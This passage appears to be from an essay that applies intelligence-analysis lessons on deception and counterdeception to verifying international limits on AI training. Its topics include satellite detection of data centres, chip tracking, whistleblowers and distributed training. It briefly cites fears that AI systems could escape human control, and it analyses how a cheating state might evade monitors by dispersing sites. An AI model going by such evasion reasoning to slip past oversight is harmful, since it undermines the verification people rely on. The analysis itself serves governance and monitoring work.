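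Peacetime may also encourage earlier use. William Harris, who suspected the Soviet Union of falsifying its missile tests, pointed out to Axelrod that an asset with a constant yearly risk of exposure loses much of its value between important events if those events are rare. Its owner may then do better to use it in peacetime, for instance to influence which weapons the other side buys. That would make a deception about missile accuracy more plausible in principle, but the evidence that one took place is still thin.

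### Why alertness is not enough

Counterdeception means recognising that someone is deceiving you and recovering the truth. Heuer doubts that becoming more suspicious, an analyst's natural response, helps much. Magicians have little trouble fooling even alert audiences. An analyst who distrusts all his reports has to fall back on what he already believed. If he distrusts only some, he will probably pick those that contradict his beliefs, and a good deceiver has made sure that these are the true ones.

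Deception is also a tempting explanation because it makes sense of confusing events, lets analysts feel clever for detecting it and supports their belief that the enemy is wicked. Heuer adds that almost any evidence can fit it, so the idea becomes "almost immune to disconfirmation" once someone adopts it. A puzzling event may instead result from a blunder or an order that nobody carried out.

According to Whaley, a victim who suspects deception has four options. He can back his own guess about the enemy's plan, guard against every possibility, choose at random, or panic. Guarding against everything makes sense only if survival is at stake and the victim is several times stronger than his enemy. Skill at deceiving others gives little protection against being deceived. The British deceived Germany repeatedly, yet for more than a year after Hitler had given up his plan to invade Britain, they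 took seriously his pretence that he still meant to do so.

Another proposal was to give more weight to immediate signs of an attack and less to general assumptions about the enemy. The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor, and found that the victims had discounted such signs each time. Heuer agrees that analysts are usually too slow to change their minds, but points out that Ben-Zvi looked only at attacks that happened. Troops also gather for exercises and bluffs, so an analyst who always followed the advice would raise many more false alarms.

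Heuer also expects little from collecting more information. In experiments, extra information generally made people more confident without making them more accurate. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because satellite photographs largely settled how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961. Heuer accepts that better sensors help with narrow questions like this. But the photographs did not show what Khrushchev would do with his missiles the following year. Axelrod even suggests that better observation may increase the scope for deception, presumably because governments come to rely on what they can see.

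Heuer proposed a permanent staff to argue that deception was taking place, since few analysts have time to build a complicated alternative to their own view. American agencies have not consistently supported work against foreign denial and deception. Bruce (2020) identifies high points under only two directors of central intelligence, William Casey in the 1980s and James Woolsey in the 1990s. He also quotes the warning specialist Cynthia Grabo, who thought experts might sometimes be as vulnerable to deception as novices.

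### Jones's lemma

Deception is easier to detect when the target has more channels of information, unless the deceiver controls those too. Deception specialists call this Jones's lemma, after R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence during the Second World War. For example, a hoaxer on the telephone needs only a convincing voice, because the victim can only hear him. British bombers dropped strips of metal foil that looked like aircraft on German radar, and Jones noted that this worked best while the Germans relied on radar of a single frequency.

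If a decoy has an 80 per cent chance of fooling each of three sensors, and the sensors fail independently, it has only a 51 per cent chance of fooling all three. But sources may not be independent. Two photographs from the same satellite will share its blind spots, and two agents may have heard the same rumour. The British controlled practically all of Germany's agents in Britain and coordinated their reports through one committee, so agreement among several agents gave German intelligence little independent confirmation.

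The lemma implies that analysts should ask how hard it would have been for the opponent to corrupt each channel. A new source that nobody has had time to tamper with may be worth more than a fourth report of a familiar kind. This advice is hard to follow because, as Heuer describes, people trust a few reports that agree more than a larger set with some contradictions, even though real events usually leave contradictory traces and a well-run deception may not.

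### Competing hypotheses

Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, published by the CIA in 1999, describes a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation and all the significant evidence in a table, then marks which explanations each piece of evidence is consistent with. He tries to eliminate explanations and keeps the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, he checks how far the result depends on a few items that might be wrong, and writes down what future events would change his mind.

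Evidence that fits every explanation does not help an analyst choose between them, however impressive it looks. In early June 1944 a German analyst could have listed three explanations for the activity near Rogachev: a main offensive, a supporting attack and a sham. The activity fitted all three. The strongest evidence against a main offensive was that all five known Soviet tank armies were in the south. Checking that evidence would have led him to ask how he knew there were no others.

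Experiments have given little support to the analysis of competing hypotheses. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the method reduced people's tendency to favour their first idea, but only among those with no professional experience of analysis. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) gave a probability problem to two groups of intelligence analysts, one of them newly trained in the method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's final estimates were slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts reduced the error by 61 per cent.

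Their problem had no deceiver in it, so the method may still help against deception, though there is some reason to expect the opposite. The procedure eliminates explanations that conflict with the evidence, so a deceiver can get the truth eliminated by planting a few items that conflict with it. A vague suspicion of deception is never eliminated, because it conflicts with nothing. To make the comparison fair, the analyst has to describe a particular deception, including what the opponent is hiding, which channels he has corrupted and what traces he could not have suppressed.

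### What decoys reveal

Analysts who recognise a decoy can learn from it, because the side that built it had to decide that the real thing was worth protecting, and had to know what it looked like and roughly how many there would be. In 1944 British intelligence used German decoy sites for the V-2, the rocket that later bombed London, to help estimate how many the Germans meant to fire. The estimate was about 800 rockets a month, compared with the 900 the Germans planned.

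The method works only if the deceiver expects the enemy to believe his decoys. If he thought the enemy would recognise and count them, he could build extra ones to suggest a larger force. The method also works better if the enemy hides the fact that he has recognised the decoys. If he stops bombing them, the deceiver knows they have failed and may change the design.

### The arithmetic of silence

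Often an analyst has no decoy or suspicious report to study because his sources have found nothing. Heuer advises asking what traces a hidden plan would leave and how likely those sources would be to detect them. People rarely do this well. In one experiment, even experts failed to notice that large parts of a diagram of possible faults were missing.

If 100 of 1,000 equally suspicious countries have a hidden weapons programme, an analyst's starting estimate for any one of them is 10 per cent. Suppose he has three independent channels, each of which detects half of all hidden programmes. On average, all three will miss 12.5 of the 100 programmes (100 × 0.5³). With no false alarms, the channels will also report nothing about the 900 innocent countries, so a country with no reports against it has a 12.5 in 912.5 chance of hiding a programme, or 1.4 per cent.

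If the three channels always fail together, perhaps because the programme is underground and all three observe from above, 50 programmes go undetected. Finding nothing then lowers the probability of a programme only to 5.3 per cent, the same as if the analyst had one channel.

Suppose each channel also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of innocent countries. At least one channel will then give an alarm for 87.5 of the guilty countries and about 128 of the innocent ones. The table shows what different results would mean.

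| Result | Guilty countries | Innocent countries | Probability of a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, independent channels, no false alarms | 12.5 | 900 | 1.4% |
| Silence, channels that fail together, no false alarms | 50 | 900 | 5.3% |
| At least one alarm, independent channels | 87.5 | 128 | 41% |
| Exactly one alarm, independent channels | 37.5 | 122 | 24% |
| Two or three alarms, independent channels | 50 | 6.5 | 88% |
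| Three alarms, independent channels | 12.5 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Three alarms that all repeat one source | 50 | 45 | 53% |

A single alarm is more likely to be false than true, even though each channel correctly clears 95 per cent of innocent countries. If three channels raise the alarm, the chance that it is true is about 99 per cent if they are independent, but only about 53 per cent if they all rely on the same informant. These numbers are invented, and real analysts seldom know their detection rates to within a factor of two, but the difference is large enough that tracing reports to their origin is worth a good deal of effort.

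Analysts should assume a lower detection rate when an opponent hides things well. If each channel would find only one hidden programme in ten, silence from all three still lowers the probability that a programme exists, though only from 10 to about 7.5 per cent. An analyst who reads silence as proof of good concealment, as the CIA did with Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories, holds a suspicion that no evidence can count against. His estimate would rise whether or not his sources found something, which is inconsistent because the average of his possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the estimate he started with.

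Silence can justify suspicion when an innocent country would not have been silent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. He was right, and his reasoning was sound because continued publication would have given him less reason to suspect a bomb.

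## What the record implies for monitoring large, distributed computing projects

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which they fear could help terrorists make weapons or could escape human control. During training, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting a program until it performs well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the monitor's job into verifying that the computing each state declares obeys the rules and verifying that no state is using computers it has not declared.

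Monitors looking for an undeclared data centre face much the same task as those who looked for missile sites, because both kinds of site are large and need heavy equipment that satellites can photograph. Learning what a data centre is doing is more like judging a dual-use laboratory, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions with a permitted one, and the building looks the same in either case.

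### What satellites show

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, maps AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these centres from warehouses and factories. The chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on its roof. Backup generators stand in rows along the walls, and a nearby substation connects the site to the electricity grid.

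Analysts who know what one site looks like can recognise others, as American photo-interpreters did in Cuba. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's staff found a large area of freshly cleared land there and matched its buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

The cooling equipment also indicates how much computing a building can hold. Epoch AI's staff count the units and their fans, estimate the capacity of each from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, and calculate

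IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, were visible at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Their estimated total cooling capacity was 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 MW.

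Few estimates will be that close. The equipment's real capacity can be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. The model's results have fallen between 77 and 118 per cent of reference values from other sources, but Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those values, so the range probably understates the error at a new site. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. Such a mistake once led the analysts to estimate 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips, yet have no obvious fans outside.

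Satellite pictures can sometimes show whether a building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by the Chinese company Huawei. In June 2025 the analysts concluded that one building was operating because its fans had left coloured smears in the image. A satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so moving blades appear in several places. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above that building but none above a second one, where a crane was still standing. Missing vapour is weak evidence that a building is idle, because visible vapour depends on the weather. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. In August the analysts put the campus at 170 MW, with computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which researchers use as a unit.

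Construction is the easiest stage to watch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) compares satellite images with company announcements for a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it also pushed back the site's promised opening from autumn 2025 to December 2026.

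The study reports permits for 15 gas turbines at the Colossus data centre that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. An aerial photograph from the spring of 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image that October showed 12. A treaty monitor would make a similar comparison at a declared site, between what the owner has reported and what is standing there.

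Everyone already knew where these two sites were. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs much less suitable for finding a data centre from scratch, because even a very large one may look like any other industrial building. Open-source researchers did find 320 new missile silos in China in 2021 (Korda, 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*), but few harmless structures look like a silo. China had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023 (Hanso, 2025, *More than Meets the AI*), and a method that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them would produce more than 30 false alarms.

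Epoch AI has nevertheless expanded its coverage quickly. In November 2025 it covered 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at 44 per cent, across 86 sites, by September 2026 and 46 per cent by 3 December, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent.

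Epoch AI's searches usually begin with a news story, a company statement or an earlier database, and most of the sites it lists are in the United States, where companies and local governments publish a great deal. A state that was breaking an agreement would publish nothing, so the 46 per cent figure is not the chance of discovering an undeclared site. Epoch AI also warns that it misses many data centres below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of computing.

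*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sets the limit much lower, stating that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s. This seems optimistic for a site whose owner is trying to hide it, given the Federation's doubts about far larger ones. The amount of computing that fits under the limit depends on the hardware. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice what an H100 needs, so the same amount of computing on Huawei's chips would be easier to see.

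### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that monitors concentrate on tracking chips rather than rely on finding secret buildings. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. When the paper was published, more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity went to uses other than AI, so a monitor who inspected buildings would spend most of the effort on the wrong ones. There are also far fewer places that make chips than places that could house them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the essential machines.

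A monitor could count chips as they left the factory and follow each to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if this worked, the monitor would need to search for hidden computers only once, at the start of the agreement, because no new chips could reach a hidden site afterwards.

The difficulty is accounting for the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, and attributed about 1.1 million more to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to small companies and unknown buyers. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. A project with 100,000 chips would need only half of one per cent of the total, so ruling one out would require accounts with a smaller margin of error than that.

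Unexplained gaps would also be hard to interpret. Owners throw away failed chips, presumably without always keeping records. Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its old weapons, and a company without records would have similar trouble proving that it had discarded 2,000 missing chips.

Advanced AI chips are already being smuggled into China despite US export restrictions. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he explained the supply chain was very complicated because Nvidia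 sells chips to other companies, which build them into computers.

Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Senators also questioned the company's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang's admission that smuggling happens is good evidence that it does, because an executive has strong commercial reasons to deny it, but the admission does not show how many chips are involved.

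Smugglers are evading a ban that China never accepted. An agreement signed by both governments might work better, because each would have a duty to stop the trade on its own side, but a government that meant to cheat would be unlikely to stop it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers, both to enforce the existing controls and to learn how people evade them. A treaty monitor would need the same information.

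### Staff as witnesses

A large project also needs people who understand its purpose and could reveal it. A defector did more than any satellite to expose Biopreparat. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to the most advanced AI. That is few enough for a monitor to notice if many of them changed jobs and stopped publishing, much as Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

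Scher suggests paying whistleblowers and offering them and their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also proposes interviews and inspections at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand such inspections at any facility, and the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. Governments may find it politically awkward to do so, so even a strong legal right to inspect may provide little information.

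The number of potential witnesses may fall because AI companies are working to automate their own research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of that research by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project that needed fifty people would be much safer from defectors than one that needed five thousand.

### What a declared data centre is doing

Photographs reveal little about what a data centre is for, even when the monitor knows where it is. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images could not readily show how many chips a building held, what type they were, or how much power they used. Epoch AI has since shown that outsiders can estimate the power reasonably well. But it often has to infer the type of chip from ownership, and it admits that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it.

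Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to six other sources of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep a record of their activity for confidential analysis | Technical problems remain, and states may not trust the manufacturer |
| Devices on network connections | They copy the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
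| Sensors for power and similar measurements | They show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Checking needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | Other states cannot easily check the results |

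Baker and colleagues believe that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. The three layers that rely on people could start soon, but the three that rely on devices need years of development, and they expect that cheaters could evade the device-based layers until then.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how a state could prove what its computers had done without revealing its secrets. For each piece of work, the data centre would calculate a short string of characters from the code and data. The string would reveal nothing about the code or data, but it would no longer match them if anyone altered them later. The state would then send the code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides had jointly built and guarded. Computers there would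 confirm that the code and data matched the string, test whether the work had obeyed the rules, and report only the result.

Existing security features in some chips, or new devices fitted to the network, could produce these strings. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort.

The scheme works only if the state submits all its work, so the monitor also has to account for chip time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If it can prove what it did with 95 per cent of them, 360,000 are unaccounted for, the equivalent of 500 chips running all month. That may be harmless at one site, but twenty such sites would together have the equivalent of 10,000 chips unaccounted for.

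Scher and Thiergart describe a way to make such remainders less useful. Chips training a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while chips used to answer questions send out mainly text. An inspector could let, for example, 128 chips communicate freely with one another but restrict their connection to everything else, leaving enough capacity to send text but not to train a model jointly with chips outside the group. The inspector would need physical access to the equipment but would not need to see any code.

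How well all this would work is still uncertain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert opinion on building verification into hardware ranges from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The more hopeful documents come from a small community. Miles Brundage helped write both of the 2025 reports, Aaron Scher contributed to the Oxford one and wrote his own, and both took part in the discussion behind the UN paper. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

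### Training across several sites

Monitoring is harder if a project can use many small data centres together. In ordinary training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, the groups exchange results and apply the same correction to their copies. *Agora* (2026) lists this method's assumptions: very fast connections of a known layout, identical chips, and a stable set of hardware controlled by one operator. Engineers can relax the first assumption by letting the groups work longer between exchanges.

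Google trained its first Gemini models in more than one data centre. Its private network was fast enough to use the ordinary method of exchanging results at every step. Public experiments have tried slower connections and independent machines. One of these, INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in 2024, according to *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026). In 2025 another group trained one with 7.5 billion, dividing the model between the participants. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), which describes that run, suggests that such methods may be further along than many researchers realise.

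These models were small compared with Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which had 405 billion parameters and was trained in the company's own data centres in 2024. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* also notes that earlier methods still required a lot of memory and communication. *Agora* aims to go further by letting anyone join training over the open internet.

In December 2025 China opened a research network that connects 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a company blog post, reports that the network achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre, but that figure means little without details of what the network was computing when it was measured.

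By late 2026, a company with fast private connections had trained a leading model at several sites, while the experiments with ordinary connections were encouraging but much smaller. A government that wanted to break an agreement would resemble Google more than volunteers on the internet. Scher and Thiergart add that it would not need to be as efficient as a single site. If splitting the work among twenty data centres made it 30 per cent more expensive, a determined state could still afford it.

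### One large site or twenty small ones

Suppose a forbidden project needs 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 120 MW at a single site. If the monitor has a 90 per cent chance of finding that site, the project has a 10 per cent chance of escaping detection. If the state instead divides the project among n sites, and the monitor has a probability p of finding each one independently, the chance that the monitor finds none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ.

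With twenty sites and a 10 per cent chance of finding each, all of them escape 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The state gains almost nothing, even though each site is nine times less likely to be found than the single large one. If the chance of finding each site falls to 5 per cent, all twenty escape 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The table shows the chance of finding each site that the monitor needs to do as well as it would against the single large one.

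| Number of sites | Chips at each | Power at each | Chance of finding each site that cancels the benefit of dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 120 MW | 90% |
| 2 | 50,000 | 60 MW | 68% |
| 5 | 20,000 | 24 MW | 37% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 6 MW | 11% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 2.3% |

Dispersal therefore helps a cheat only if each site's chance of being found falls quickly enough as the sites shrink. The chance of detection by satellite may well fall that quickly. A 6 MW site is below even Koopmanschap and Barten's limit, and a monitor relying on photographs could plausibly have less than an 11 per cent chance of finding one. But the project needs 100,000 chips however many buildings it uses. If a monitor who tracks chips has an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing that so many are missing, the cheat's chance of escape falls from 36 per cent to 18 per cent.

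The assumption that each site is detected independently is probably wrong. If all twenty sites use a type of building that analysts do not recognise, the monitor will tend to miss them all. In the extreme case where the monitor finds either every site or none, a 10 per cent chance of detection leaves a 90 per cent chance that all twenty escape, compared with 12 per cent if detections were independent. But common features also help the monitor find other sites once it has found one. Epoch AI recognised Amazon's buildings in Mississippi because it had seen one in Indiana, and twenty secret sites might share a supplier, a network or a chief engineer who knows about all of them.

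Finding one site may not expose the rest, as Western governments learned after the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. A monitor who found 5,000 undeclared chips would have to decide whether they were an isolated violation or part of a project using 100,000.

The calculation also leaves out time. If each small site has a 5 per cent chance of discovery every year, the chance that all twenty stay hidden for three years is under 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Training may take only months, but a large data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to build. A state that used existing buildings would therefore be exposed for much less time than one that built new ones.

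### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors can watch a crew destroy a missile, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. A monitor who finds an illegal data centre after training has finished may be able to seize the chips but can never be sure of having recovered every copy of the model. Monitors would therefore have to find the data centre early, as the United States found the missiles in Cuba.

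Data centres can also change their purpose much faster than a laboratory or a launch site. An operator can move chips from permitted work to forbidden training without altering the building, so a satellite could not see the change, whatever time it passed. An inspector would learn only what the computers were doing on the day of the visit. This is the main reason the 2025 proposals rely on continuous measurement inside the building.

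Monitors have to look for ever smaller amounts of hardware. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart cited estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, and that chips did 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At those rates, a project that needs 120 MW would need only about 5 MW two years later, so any fixed limit on the size of a data centre would soon be too high. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will fail before the other parts of an agreement do.

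Scher would respond by also restricting research to slow the improvement in methods. That would be even harder to verify. He cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods used in two leading models on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, too few for any monitor to find reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes more chips.

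The supply chain gives the optimists a good argument. Rocket parts and fermentation tanks come from many factories, whereas a monitor could track chips by watching fewer than twenty plants. Cheats who lost access to new chips would have to rely on those they had hidden at the start. Harack and colleagues also built their proposals on pessimistic assumptions, including that training across separate sites would lose little efficiency and that methods would improve quickly, so showing that dispersal works does not refute them.

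Harack and colleagues' plan is more vulnerable to politics, because it would require governments to let foreign inspectors examine and monitor the hardware in their data centres, possibly including those that serve armies and intelligence agencies. The researchers think neutral computers and encrypted data could make this acceptable. The failed talks on access to Russia's military biological laboratories are not an encouraging precedent.
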